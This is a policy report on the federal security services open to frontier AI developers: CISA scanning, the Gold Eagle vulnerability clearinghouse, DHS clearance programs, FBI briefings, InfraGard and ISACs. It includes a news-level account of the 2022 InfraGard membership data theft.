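Computers use the domain name system (DNS) to turn a website's name into a numerical address. With protective DNS, a contractor routes these lookups through a service that blocks connections to names linked to malicious activity, which outside scanning cannot do. The service stops a known phishing page from loading when an employee clicks a link to it, and it may stop malicious software already inside the network from contacting the attacker.

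The filter gives some protection against theft, since an intruder has to send stolen files somewhere. But a careful intruder would use a newly registered domain or a file-sharing service that the company's own staff use, and the filter would probably allow both.

### Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation

CyberScoop reports that designation gives an industry access to federal systems "like Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM)". CDM is a CISA program that gives federal agencies tools to track the devices, software and user accounts on their networks. The results feed into dashboards where each agency and CISA can see where the problems are.

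The claim that sector designation brings access to CDM is probably wrong. Cybersecurity Dive describes CDM as a program that protects federal networks, and the 2027 budget request would add $66 million for CDM purchases while cutting services for companies. CyberScoop cites no rule that opens the program to private companies in a designated sector and names no company that uses it. Banks and power companies have belonged to designated sectors for decades, so if designation brought access, there should be known private users.

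The writer may have meant federally supplied security tools for infrastructure owners more generally. The trend there is also unfavorable, since the same budget request would end development of the Critical Infrastructure Shared Services program. A frontier AI developer can buy similar tools commercially and very likely has them.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse launched on July 14, 2026, deals with flaws in software that many organizations share, whereas the services above look for flaws in one organization's systems. By then, AI models had become good enough at finding flaws in shared software to overwhelm the people who fix them, many of them volunteers who maintain open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse.

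President Trump ordered the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in June. The order assigned it to the Treasury, in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry and critical infrastructure operators, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). CISA and the Defense Department help run it. At the launch, the White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving and ranking reports of flaws. CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that, according to a senior official, it would also search for flaws using commercial AI models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

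Anyone can submit a vulnerability report, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Gold Eagle checks whether the flaw is real and removes duplicates. Reports that meet CISA's standards then become cases in VINCE, an online platform at Carnegie Mellon University where finders and software makers work out a fix before the flaw becomes public. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that VINCE remains CISA's main tool for this work and that Gold Eagle adds capacity to handle reports before they reach it. A team of government and industry engineers then ranks and fixes flaws, an official told CNN (Hadas Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle coordinates this work and can't order a company to repair anything.

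It is unclear who does more than submit reports. The White House declined to name the companies, though SC Media expected Anthropic to be among them. WaterISAC, the water industry's information-sharing body, confirms in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it is involved and tells its members that they can apply to DHS to join directly. The June order names the AI industry alongside critical infrastructure operators, so a developer doesn't need sector status to participate.

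Specialists disagreed about how much Gold Eagle would add. The most detailed criticism is in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), published a month after the launch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, thought a clearinghouse could be valuable if it filtered out noise and sent fixes to everyone who needed them. But she warned that the Carnegie Mellon team behind VINCE had too few analysts, and according to the article, reports could wait weeks or months without more money. She also objected to the Treasury's leading role, because researchers and software makers have built trust with CISA and Carnegie Mellon over decades.

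Other experts questioned the need for Gold Eagle. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software security firm Corridor, said private companies were already doing the job well and the government should rebuild CISA instead. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, thought that checking whether reports were real had become less of a problem as organizations learned to use the new models. Both work in the industry Gold Eagle might compete with, and Chainguard runs its own coordination project. Lorenc still saw an important role for the government in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

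That role matters because repairs are slow. The security company Mandiant calculated in March 2026 that patches arrived an average of seven days after attackers could exploit the flaws. Gold Eagle could shorten this delay by directing software makers to the most dangerous flaws first, but it won't supply the staff that a hospital or water utility needs to install the patches.

A frontier AI developer could benefit because it relies on open-source code as much as other technology companies do. It could also report flaws that its own models find. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advises companies to check which legal protections cover information before they share it. A senior official told The Record that Gold Eagle is based on the 2015 information-sharing act, but according to Latham & Watkins, the June order doesn't address whether submissions would be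 exempt from public records requests.

A database of serious, unfixed flaws would also be a security risk, because it would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. Moussouris called it "a juicy target". Developers should probably report flaws in widely shared software to the database, but be more careful with details of their own internal systems.

### What an outside scan shows about a frontier AI developer

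A large AI company with a mature security team probably scans its own systems more often than CISA would, and with better knowledge of what they are for. CISA could still catch an occasional mistake, such as a server that an engineer opened to the internet for a weekend test and forgot about, or old equipment from an acquired startup that nobody has checked. An outside scan is useful in these cases because it doesn't rely on the team's assumptions, but it can only find the problem if the address is on CISA's scan list.

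The scanning schedule is a weakness against fast attackers. CISA waits seven days before rescanning a machine with no known flaws, while Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Scanners also recognize only flaws that someone has already described, so a foreign intelligence service that had found a new one could use it against a machine that had passed its scan.

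Like a site survey, a scan leaves out most of what protects model weights. It can't detect an intruder using a stolen password or malicious code that a supplier has put into a routine update. Weights may also sit in cloud storage, where overly loose permissions can expose them even if the software has no flaws. A developer could receive a clean report every week while someone was stealing its models, because a clean report means only that CISA found no known problems on the listed addresses at the time of the scan.

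Scanning is free and takes little effort, so a developer loses little by enrolling. The main drawback is that CISA would hold a current record of the developer's exposed weaknesses. The most useful finding might be a machine the security team didn't know about, because the team would then know its inventory was incomplete and could look for other missing machines.

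## Security clearances for company staff

A company can learn about its own weaknesses from scans and site visits. The government may know who is trying to exploit them, but it often classifies that information, and officials can normally share it only with people who hold a security clearance. A personnel clearance is a government decision that a person may receive classified information up to a stated level, provided they need it for their work. Most clearance holders get theirs through a federal job or contract, but DHS runs a program for people at infrastructure companies who have neither.

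### The Private Sector Clearance Program

DHS set up the Private Sector Clearance Program in 2006, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Update for the Private Sector Clearance Program* (2018). CISA now runs it under a longer name that also includes state, local and tribal officials. The newest detailed accounts of how it works date from 2022 and 2023, before CISA's staff losses, so some steps may have changed.

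The program clears people who can act on a classified warning. DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment for the Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program* (2011) lists three kinds of candidate: leaders of industry councils, owners or senior executives with the authority to make changes, and subject-matter experts. By the time of CISA's *Revision of a Currently Approved Information Collection* (2022), candidates qualified by belonging to an industry council or association, or by having a job protecting infrastructure. Their work also had to require the information, a condition called "need to know". A head of security fits these criteria much better than an AI researcher.

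A federal employee has to nominate company staff for a clearance, so a company can't start the process alone. In 2018, those who could nominate included CISA's protective security advisors, DHS staff who worked with particular sectors, and officials at each sector's lead agency. A company that has had an assist visit therefore already knows at least one person who could probably nominate its staff.

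The nominator fills in DHS Form 9014, which takes about 10 minutes. It covers the candidate's employer, job title, critical infrastructure sector, US citizenship and requested clearance level, and includes a written case for granting access. A senior official then approves or rejects the nomination. A DHS security specialist asks for the candidate's Social Security number and date and place of birth only after approval, so that the department doesn't collect sensitive details about people it won't sponsor.

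The candidate then completes Standard Form 86, the government's questionnaire for national security positions, submits fingerprints and authorizes a credit check. Investigators may look into a person's finances, foreign contacts, travel, criminal conduct and drug use, and may interview neighbors and former employers, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Security Clearances Don’t Determine Whom a President Can Trust*. In the process DHS described in 2011, the department could grant an interim clearance after some initial checks while the full investigation continued. Successful candidates signed a nondisclosure agreement, took annual training and were periodically reinvestigated.

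A company also can't use the program to vet its own workforce. According to the 2011 account, DHS reported its decision to the candidate and the program office, and not even the program office saw the investigation file. A frontier AI developer worried about spies among its researchers would learn little from the process, and most researchers wouldn't qualify for sponsorship anyway.

### Level, cost, time and numbers

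Company staff usually receive Secret clearances, the middle of the three main levels. A sponsoring agency can sponsor someone for higher access case by case if it finds that the person has a "demonstrated and foreseeable need" for Top Secret information or specially restricted programs. This rule comes from the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13549* (2010), which set common standards for sharing classified information with states and companies. The Director of National Intelligence separately controls access to sensitive compartmented information, which protects intelligence sources and methods.

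Companies don't appear to pay for the clearance. Under the 2010 order, the sponsoring agency reimburses DHS for processing the application unless the two agree otherwise. DHS's *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, a 2023 filing, puts the government's yearly cost at $301,584. That covers the wages of the one and a half employees who handle the requests, so the background investigations must cost extra. The government does not reimburse companies for their employees' time.

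DHS does not appear to publish processing times for this program, and the closest recent figure is for Top Secret clearances across the government. According to Homeland Security News Wire, GAO reported in February 2026 that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances took an average of 206 days as of early 2025, against a goal of 114. A Secret clearance should be quicker because the investigation is less extensive. But a candidate in the DHS program first needs a nominator and a senior official's approval, and either could take weeks. If a company waits for a crisis before applying, its staff will probably get their clearances too late to help.

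It is also unclear how many people hold one of these clearances. The public figures are estimates of how many request forms DHS expects each year:

| Year of estimate | Expected forms per year | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 450 | The Private Sector Clearance Program |
| 2018 | 660 | The same program, plus DHS's cyber information-sharing program |
| 2022 | 550 | Both of these, plus state and local nominees |

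The first figure comes from DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Private Sector Clearance Program Request* (2012), and the second from its *Private Sector Clearance Program, Cooperative Research and Development Agreement* (2018). DHS expected 360 of the 660 forms in the second figure to come from the cyber program and only about 300 from the original one. It had lowered its estimate for the original program by 200 after seeing how many forms arrived.

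These figures are all old, and they overstate the number of new clearances because the same form covers reinvestigations, changes of employer and upgrades to a higher level. Even so, they show that the program is small. At 550 forms a year, there would be fewer than one for every ten organizations enrolled in CISA's free scanning service in 2024.

### The legal basis

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2014. Under section 662 of title 6, the U.S. Code's *Clearances*, the Secretary of Homeland Security "shall make available the process of application" to four groups:

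- appropriate representatives of sector coordinating councils, the industry bodies that speak for each sector
- sector information sharing and analysis organizations, which pass threat information among their members
- owners and operators of critical infrastructure
- "any other person that the Secretary determines appropriate"

Under the fourth group, the Secretary could legally open the process to a frontier AI developer's staff whether or not the president has made AI a critical infrastructure sector. However, section 662 guarantees only a way to apply, and doesn't require the government to nominate, approve or brief anyone.

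Executive Order 13549 is similarly flexible. Its definition of the private sector covers companies that the Secretary has determined to be part of the country's critical infrastructure, and experts who help protect it. It also covers anyone else who can't get a clearance through the industrial security program but needs one in the Secretary's judgment. The order creates no right enforceable in court, but it requires every agency to accept a clearance that another agency has granted under it, so the FBI can't insist on a new investigation of someone DHS has already cleared.

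In 2013 another order, Executive Order 13636, directed DHS to speed up clearances for staff at infrastructure companies. According to DHS, the order gave priority to a list of infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. DHS was supposed to process staff from a power company on that list before staff from a small software firm, even if both were eligible. The order predates the 2024 list of systemically important entities, and it is not clear whether companies on the newer list get the same priority.

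The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13691* (2015) gave companies a way to seek clearances through information-sharing organizations. It directed DHS to encourage companies to form these organizations around a sector, a region or "any other affinity", including a response to a new kind of threat. CISA's operations center can sign voluntary agreements with the organizations, and the DHS Secretary decides whether they and their members are eligible for the clearances those agreements require. Frontier AI developers could therefore form an organization and seek clearances through it without waiting for the president to create an AI sector, though DHS would still have to agree that they needed the clearances.

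### Keeping classified material at a company

A personnel clearance allows someone to receive classified information, but they can't take a classified document back to the office unless the government has also approved the company and the place where it will store the document.

The 2015 order provided the basis for the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program, which covers companies as well as individuals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program (NISP)* (2018) describes it as a DHS program for sharing classified cybersecurity information with employees of private companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants. A company executive signs a security agreement with DHS. The company names a security contact, who must be eligible for classified access and keeps DHS informed about the company and its cleared employees.

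A defense contractor must appoint a facility security officer to supervise its handling of classified information. Under *DHS CCIPP* (32 CFR 117.22, 2020), DHS takes on similar responsibilities for the company, which must cooperate with DHS security officials. This arrangement suits a company that has no classified work of its own and needs to hear about threats a few times a year.

Joining the program doesn't by itself allow a company to store classified material. Under the regulations, a finding that a company is eligible for access "does not convey authority to store classified information". The company also needs storage approval from its responsible security agency, which is DHS for this program, as set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Safeguarding classified information*. Without that approval, cleared employees have to read or hear the information at a government building or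 another approved site.

### How a facility clearance differs

Most companies that handle classified information do so under the National Industrial Security Program, which exists mainly for government contractors. A company in that program needs a facility clearance, a finding that the company itself is eligible to access classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) makes that finding for the Defense Department and many other agencies.

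The National Law Review's *Facility Clearances 101* explains how a company gets a facility clearance. A government contracting office or a cleared contractor must sponsor the company and show that a specific contract requires access to classified information. Once DCSA accepts the request, the company has 20 days to submit a package that includes an ownership chart, a security agreement, a certificate about foreign interests and a list of its key managers. DCSA then investigates whether foreign owners or investors could influence the company, and also examines its parent companies and private equity backers. DCSA field staff continue to oversee the company's security once it has the clearance.

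| | Private Sector Clearance Program | Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program | Ordinary facility clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| How it starts | A federal official nominates an employee | A company executive signs a security agreement with DHS | An agency or cleared contractor sponsors the company for a specific contract |
| Who gets access | The employee | The company and its cleared employees | The company and its cleared employees |
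| Who oversees it | DHS | DHS | DCSA, for most agencies |
| Storage on site | No | Only with separate approval | Only with separate approval |

A facility clearance takes more work to get than a Secret clearance for one security manager, but it lets a company's staff perform classified work, which the individual clearance does not. The foreign-ownership review could be the hardest part for a frontier AI developer that has raised money from investors abroad.

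Requiring a contract is a problem for newcomers, who may need classified information to show that their product would be useful to the government. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with commercial technology companies, opened CLASS ACT, a three-year pilot that lets selected companies get sponsorship for a Top Secret facility clearance before they have a classified contract. According to Mondaq's *New DIU Program Creates Pathway For Nontraditional Contractors To Obtain Facility Clearances* (2026), the first round covered technology to counter drones and other unmanned systems at sea, and firms that invest in it. Responses were due on October 13. An AI developer would have had little reason to apply, though a later round could cover AI.

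### A security chief without a classified contract

Suppose the head of security at a frontier AI developer wants to know which foreign intelligence services are trying to steal the company's model weights. She is a US citizen with no clearance. Her company can't use the facility clearance process because it has no classified contract, so she asks about the DHS program.

She first needs someone to nominate her. While AI is not a designated critical infrastructure sector, the best candidate is CISA's local adviser or someone at DHS who already works with the company. If the company has signed a cyber information-sharing agreement with CISA, the staff who manage it may also be able to nominate her. If the president designated AI as a sector, a lead agency would be responsible for working with AI companies, and she would know which office to ask. This is probably the largest practical difference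 that designation would make to her application, though it would be smaller if the new lead agency had few staff, as many existing ones do.

The nominator then has to show that the nominee belongs to an eligible group. Form 9014 has a field for the nominee's critical infrastructure sector, but AI is not a designated sector. The nominator could enter information technology, which probably covers the company already, or ask the Secretary to use the power to admit "any other person". Designating AI as a sector would make either argument unnecessary. It might also give the nominee's company a seat on an industry council, and council membership was one of the grounds for sponsorship in 2022.

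She has a strong case for needing the information, with or without sector designation, because her job is to protect an asset that foreign governments want and she can change how the company guards it. But the senior official who reviews the nomination may ask why this company should come before a power company or a hospital network. Designation would help her answer, though listing her company as a systemically important entity should help more.

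Designation would not change the background investigation. Investigators would still ask about the applicant's finances and foreign contacts, and large debts or an undisclosed foreign bank account could still lead to a denial. An applicant who had recently left a government job with a clearance might save time, since Form 9014 can also be used to reinstate an old clearance or to accept one from another agency.

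Her clearance would normally be at the Secret level. That may be too low, because an agency that learned of a plot from a human source or an intercepted message might classify the details as Top Secret or restrict them further. She could ask for higher access, but her sponsor would have to find that she had a specific need for it, and designation wouldn't change that requirement. She would find it hard to show a need for information without knowing whether it exists. An official who has seen the intelligence could make that case for her more easily.

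A successful applicant would have a clearance but no classified documents in her office. If her company wanted a lasting arrangement with DHS, it could ask to join the Classified Critical Infrastructure Protection Program. Sector designation might help more here, because the regulation describes participants as companies that own or operate critical infrastructure and refers to the official list of sectors. Until such a designation, DHS would decide whether the company's place in the information technology sector was enough.

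### Limits of a clearance

A clearance doesn't entitle its holder to a briefing. An official still has to decide that she needs a particular piece of information, and someone has to arrange a meeting. A clearance also doesn't give her an account on the government's classified networks, since each agency sets its own rules for access to its systems. A cleared security chief could go a year without receiving any useful information if no agency contacted her.

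She may also be unable to act on what she hears. For example, officials might tell her that a foreign intelligence service has found a way into a model of network switch, hundreds of which her company uses. The engineers who could replace the switches have no clearances, so she can't tell them why the work is urgent. If she orders the replacement without giving a reason, they may put it off, or guess the reason and talk about it. DHS could also clear one or two senior engineers, but a large repair can involve dozens of people, and each nomination needs its own justification.

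The most sensitive intelligence also has to stay in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room built and approved to prevent eavesdropping, and many technology companies don't have access to one. On September 3, 2026, the Defense Department announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for military bases and other sites around the country. Mondaq's *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities For Cleared Contractors* (2026) explains that they are meant to help defense suppliers, and that a company still needs a facility clearance to do classified contract work. A company with no such work can't count on using one, so its security chief will probably have to travel to a federal office, which is slow when an attack is already under way.

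Non-citizens face the hardest limit, because the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens. Frontier AI developers recruit researchers and engineers from around the world, and Google DeepMind is headquartered in London. The person who best understands how a company stores its model weights may therefore be someone DHS can't clear. Designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector would not change the citizenship rule.

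Officials have some ways around these limits. One is a one-day read-in, which lets a person without a full clearance attend a particular classified briefing after promising to keep it secret. This can work well when an agency needs to warn a chief executive quickly, but the agency has to be willing, and the executive still faces the same problem of what to tell the engineers. Executive Order 13549 does not set out a general procedure for read-ins, but it preserves agency heads' power to disclose classified information to people who are not normally eligible, in an emergency and when necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or to defend the homeland. The slow theft of a company's research might not qualify.

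The other common answer is to declassify part of the information. An agency can remove the details that would reveal how it learned of a threat and release the rest, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses or the software flaw it exploits. Engineers of any nationality can then act on the warning without a secure room. DHS said in 2018 that the "vast majority" of what it shares with companies is unclassified. However, declassification takes time and can remove the context that makes a warning persuasive. For example, a company might receive a routine-looking list of suspicious addresses without the classified explanation that a foreign government is using them against AI companies in particular.

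A prompt unclassified warning is usually more useful than a secret briefing for fixing a specific flaw, because the people who do the repairs can read it. Clearances help more with larger decisions that a few executives can make on their own, such as spending heavily on defenses against a particular country or moving a sensitive project to a safer site. A frontier AI developer would therefore get most of the benefit from clearing two or three senior people, and it should request those clearances well before it needs them.

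## Threat briefings from the FBI and intelligence agencies

Most government warnings to companies are unclassified, so a company can receive them without staff who hold security clearances. The FBI delivers many of these warnings because it handles both criminal and intelligence cases inside the United States and has offices around the country. CISA, the NSA and industry-run bodies also send warnings.

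CyberScoop lists tailored threat intelligence as a benefit of sector designation, but a frontier AI developer can already use most of the channels below. InfraGard is the only FBI program among them that requires a link to a critical infrastructure sector.

| Channel | Who can use it | Link to a critical infrastructure sector required? | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI private sector coordinator | Any company that contacts its field office | No | One in each field office |
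| InfraGard | US citizens who pass FBI record checks | Yes | More than 32,000 members in March 2024 |
| Domestic Security Alliance Council | Large companies that already work with the FBI | No | More than 800 companies |
| Counterintelligence briefing | Companies that foreign spies may target | No | No membership |
| Victim notification | Any organization that attackers have breached or are about to attack | No | No membership |
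| Public advisory | Anyone | No | No membership |
| Information sharing and analysis center | Companies that meet the center's own rules | Usually a place in the industry it serves | Varies |

### The local FBI office

A company's simplest route to the FBI is to call its local field office and ask for the private sector coordinator, an employee whose job is to work with businesses. The company doesn't have to join anything first. Each field office has a coordinator, according to an archived FBI guide.

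*Field Office Connectivity*, a member guide from the Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC), explains that coordinators ask companies about their risks, arrange meetings with other FBI staff and pass on relevant threat reports. A frontier AI developer would probably benefit most from an introduction to the agents who work on foreign espionage.

Companies have also relied on informal help from FBI agents. Aaron Warner, who runs the incident response firm ProCircular, said in IT Brew's *Q&A* (2026) that his staff used to call an agent who specialized in a particular hacking group. The agent might tell them that the group had recently switched from stealing data to ransomware, so they didn't have to search for a theft that probably hadn't happened. Warner said this support had "eroded quite a bit" as the FBI reassigned cyber agents. His firm now buys more commercial intelligence, but he said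 it couldn't replace some of the contacts.

Under the FBI's September 2026 cyber strategy, field offices are supposed to establish contacts with companies before a crisis, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Releases New Cyber Strategy*. On November 30, the FBI began Countershift, a 90-day campaign to help organizations defend themselves against AI-assisted attacks. The campaign is open to everyone from Fortune 500 companies to small family businesses, according to *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks* (Sanders, 2026), so companies don't need critical infrastructure status to take part.

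The FBI's Countershift campaign provides guidance on six changes that defenders face. One is that attackers increasingly pose as job applicants, employees or suppliers, according to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*. This matters to an AI developer that hires quickly and does research that foreign governments want. But the guidance is general, so a company won't learn from it that a particular applicant works for a foreign intelligence service.

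### InfraGard

InfraGard is an FBI program, founded in 1996, for people who help protect critical infrastructure. Members join as individuals and can also join one of more than 70 local nonprofit groups that hold meetings and training.

The 2024 revision of the FBI's *Infragard Application* requires applicants to be adult US citizens. They must prove their identity and agree to checks of criminal, citizenship and other records. They choose one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and describe their connection to it. The revision drops an earlier requirement of three years' work in critical infrastructure. Passing the checks doesn't give applicants a security clearance.

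An AI developer's security staff could choose information technology as their sector on the InfraGard form. That sector had more members than any other when SecureWorld described the program. If the president made AI a separate sector, staff would have a more exact option on the form but would probably gain little else.

A Federal Register notice estimates that about 11,000 people apply to InfraGard each year. InfraGard (2024) reported more than 32,000 members in March 2024. Members can receive nonpublic FBI information and attend a monthly webinar series that the FBI helps produce. The series served more than 5,000 members in fiscal year 2025, according to the InfraGard National Members Alliance's *2025 Annual Report* (2026). That is about one in six members, if membership was still near 32,000 and the alliance counted nobody twice.

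Some of that year's webinars, such as those on protecting executives and on North Korean technology workers, would have interested an AI developer. Others covered human trafficking and children's safety in online games. InfraGard also has national councils on AI and on insider threats, where members from different industries exchange information.

There is little good evidence about whether this helps. People who identified themselves as members disagreed in the comments under an article by the security journalist Brian Krebs. One had never found the information useful and usually deleted the emails, while another valued the threat reports and local meetings. A third said it depended on the chapter. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but volunteers run much of the program locally, so one would expect its quality to vary.

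### The 2022 InfraGard data theft

In December 2022, a hacker offered the contact details of more than 80,000 InfraGard members for sale. The hacker told the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2022) that they had gained access by applying for membership under someone else's name.

The application used the name, Social Security number and birth date of the chief executive of a large financial company. It gave the executive's real phone number but an email address the hacker controlled. The FBI approved it within weeks. The executive told Krebs that nobody from the FBI had contacted them about the application.

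InfraGard required a one-time code at login, but members could choose to receive it by email, so the hacker didn't need the executive's phone. After logging in, the hacker had a friend write a short program that requested every available member record through the site's automated interface, which was meant to help members find each other. The interface let one new account copy the whole directory.

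The stolen records contained fairly little information. Only about half included an email address, and the Social Security number and birth date fields were empty. The false identity was potentially more dangerous, because the hacker could message other executives as a colleague whom the FBI had supposedly vetted. Krebs confirmed that the account could still send such messages when he published his article.

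Vetting and website design both contributed to the failure. The record checks covered a real and respectable executive, but apparently nobody confirmed that the executive had applied. A better identity check would have addressed this, but the website would still have let a genuine member copy the directory.

The FBI later reverified all members and seized the forum where the hacker had advertised the data, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *FBI Hacker Dropped Stolen Airbus Data on 9/11* (2023). Reverification may help explain why membership fell from more than 80,000 to about 32,000, though the two figures may count members differently. The identity check in the 2024 application form would make the same impersonation harder. An AI developer should still avoid posting details of its defenses on the portal and confirm unexpected messages from other members by phone.

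### The Domestic Security Alliance Council

The Domestic Security Alliance Council (DSAC) is a partnership between large companies, the FBI and DHS. DSAC's membership rules require a company to have at least $2 billion in annual US revenue, a security team in the United States and at least six months of contact with an FBI field office. The company must also have a direct effect on national security or economic stability and contribute to the work of the FBI and DHS. Members are normally for-profit companies, and membership is free.

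The council's staff check each application, the local FBI coordinator makes a recommendation, and a membership committee votes. The committee scheduled only four votes for 2026. A company with no FBI contacts could therefore wait nine months or longer to join, even if nothing goes wrong.

Members can use a private portal, receive tailored intelligence reports and attend briefings with officials. The local coordinator becomes their main contact at the FBI. The council publishes examples of how it has helped members. In one, it briefed a company's senior executives about travel to Turkey and China, and the company changed its procedures. The council chose these examples itself, so they don't show what most members get.

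The largest AI developers should easily meet the revenue requirement, but a small company with an important model may not. The rules don't mention membership of a critical infrastructure sector. An AI developer would still have to show that it affects national security or the economy, and sector designation could support that argument. The council has continued to admit companies, growing from more than 600 members in 2022, according to the archived FBI guide, to more than 800 now.

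DHS's intelligence office also holds symposia for corporate security leaders, described in HSToday's *DHS I&A Hosts 100th Corporate Security Symposium in San Diego*. Companies with Defense Department contracts can get threat intelligence from the NSA, along with free scanning and web filtering.

### Counterintelligence briefings

The FBI leads work against foreign spies inside the United States. Its agents can brief a company on how foreign intelligence services approach employees, what those services are likely to want, and which behavior staff should report. A company can request a briefing through the local coordinator, or the FBI may offer one because of something it has learned. A developer should ask for separate briefings for executives who travel to China and engineers who can copy model weights, because the two groups face different risks.

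A briefing on insider threats is necessarily limited. If the FBI is investigating a particular engineer, it may keep this from the employer, because a sudden change in the engineer's access could reveal the investigation. The company might instead get general advice to watch for unusual downloads.

The FBI may also have fewer people to give these briefings. NPR's *FBI's spy hunting squads hit with deep cuts* (2026) cites five anonymous people familiar with the matter, who said that many field offices had filled only 50 to 60 percent of their counterintelligence squad positions and that some had halved the number of squads. The sources said that field offices had followed FBI leaders' priorities by moving agents to violent crime and immigration, and had not replaced them. They said that Director Kash Patel had not ordered the cuts.

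An FBI spokesperson called the report false and said the bureau had expanded its counterintelligence task forces to more than 1,500 people. That figure includes staff from other agencies and local police, and task forces aren't the same as squads, so the task forces could have grown while the FBI's own squads shrank. NPR's sources can't be checked independently. If they are right, a company's access would depend heavily on whether its nearest field office has cut staff.

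### Victim notification

The FBI also contacts organizations that attackers have breached or are about to attack. It often learns about them while investigating another case. For example, agents might seize a hacker's server and find passwords from 20 companies. The FBI's role in responding to serious cyber incidents includes finding the attackers' other targets, according to its cyber strategy.

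A company doesn't need to apply for this service or have any formal status. The strategy says these notifications will continue and that the FBI will automatically share technical warnings with critical infrastructure owners and "trusted private-sector partners". Mondaq's *Declassified*, a law firm's summary, says the automated system is meant to shorten the time between detecting a threat and telling those partners. An AI developer could qualify as a trusted partner without sector designation, but designation might give it a clearer claim to be included.

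A company may hesitate to let agents near its research after a notification. Brett Leatherman, a senior FBI cyber official, told the Billington conference that the FBI often doesn't need a victim's intellectual property and may only need technical traces of the attack. The strategy also includes a promise to use the least intrusive method possible. These assurances are useful to a company guarding model weights, though a policy document is weaker than a law.

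A 2019 audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's system for tracking notifications to cyber victims contained incomplete and unreliable data, so managers could not be sure that the FBI had warned every victim, or how quickly. The FBI planned to replace the system, so the finding may no longer apply.

### From an intelligence report to a company

Suppose the NSA intercepts messages in which foreign intelligence officers discuss a stolen password for an account at a frontier AI developer. A warning could stall before it reaches the developer.

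First, someone has to notice the threat. The messages may need translation and may contain only a username or internet address, which an analyst then has to match to a company. A message about an unfamiliar startup could wait longer than one about a well-known bank.

The agency next has to decide whether to share what it knows. If the company resets the password immediately, the foreign officers may realize that someone is reading their messages. The agency could then lose a source that would have revealed ten later attacks. It might wait, or look for the same information in a less sensitive source.

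Intelligence Community Directive 191, issued in 2015, gives US intelligence agencies a duty to warn the intended victim when they have specific and credible information about an impending killing, serious injury or kidnapping. They can waive the duty in some cases, including when a warning would unduly endanger intelligence sources. The directive would cover a plot to kidnap an AI researcher, but not the theft of model weights.

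For cyber threats, the closest equivalent is Executive Order 13636, the 2013 order that also sped up clearances. It directs agencies to produce unclassified reports about threats to specific targets and get them to those targets quickly. The target doesn't have to be critical infrastructure, but the order provides for classified versions to go to authorized critical infrastructure companies, so critical infrastructure status may affect how much detail a company receives. Companies can't sue to enforce the order.

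If the agency decides to share, officials might remove the country involved, the date of the messages and the reason for their confidence, to protect the source. The agency that collected the information normally has to approve the wording, which can add delay when several agencies contributed. Officials can also remove so much that the warning is almost useless, for example by mentioning "possible credential theft in the technology sector" without naming the stolen account. If they named the account, the company could act within minutes.

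The FBI then has to reach the right person, which is quick if the local coordinator already knows the company's head of security. Otherwise, an agent may leave a message with a receptionist, and a careful employee may suspect a scam. If the head of security has a clearance, officials can explain some of what they removed, provided they can meet in a suitable room.

The company can now disable the account, check what it opened and look for large transfers of data. It can ask the FBI for more information but can't demand it. If the account belongs to a contractor, the company may need the contractor's records too, which adds another delay that the government can't fix.

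Agencies don't appear to publish how long each of these steps takes. In 2023, GAO named timeliness and security concerns among the long-standing obstacles to sharing cyber threat information with infrastructure owners. A late warning can still expose a spy who has been copying files for months, but it can't stop an attack that is over within hours.

### Public advisories

When many organizations face the same threat, agencies often publish a public advisory. These advisories describe how the attackers work and which technical traces they leave. Several agencies may sign the same advisory so that companies don't have to reconcile separate versions. Attackers can read the advisories too, and may change their methods in response.

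Public warnings can come months after attacks begin. On November 13, 2026, the FBI warned that attackers were using ARTEX, an AI-driven tool, to automate intrusions. They had been using it since at least August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks*. CISA followed on December 1 with an emergency bulletin about ARTEX and similar tools.

Attackers had more than two months before the public notice. The gap doesn't prove that the FBI held back a warning, because it may not have known about ARTEX in August. Leatherman said that some attackers had gone from targeting an organization to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An advisory about a tool like this helps later targets, but earlier targets have to rely on their own monitoring.

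### Information sharing and analysis centers

Companies also warn each other through information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), industry-run bodies that usually serve one sector. A center collects reports from members, security firms and government agencies. Its staff check the reports, remove the names of members that asked to stay anonymous, and send an alert with advice. They normally mark each alert to show whether members may share it with suppliers or must keep it inside the company.

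Some centers also compile daily reports from public sources. The health industry's center, Health-ISAC, has been looking at whether AI could help it compile these reports and distribute alerts faster, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

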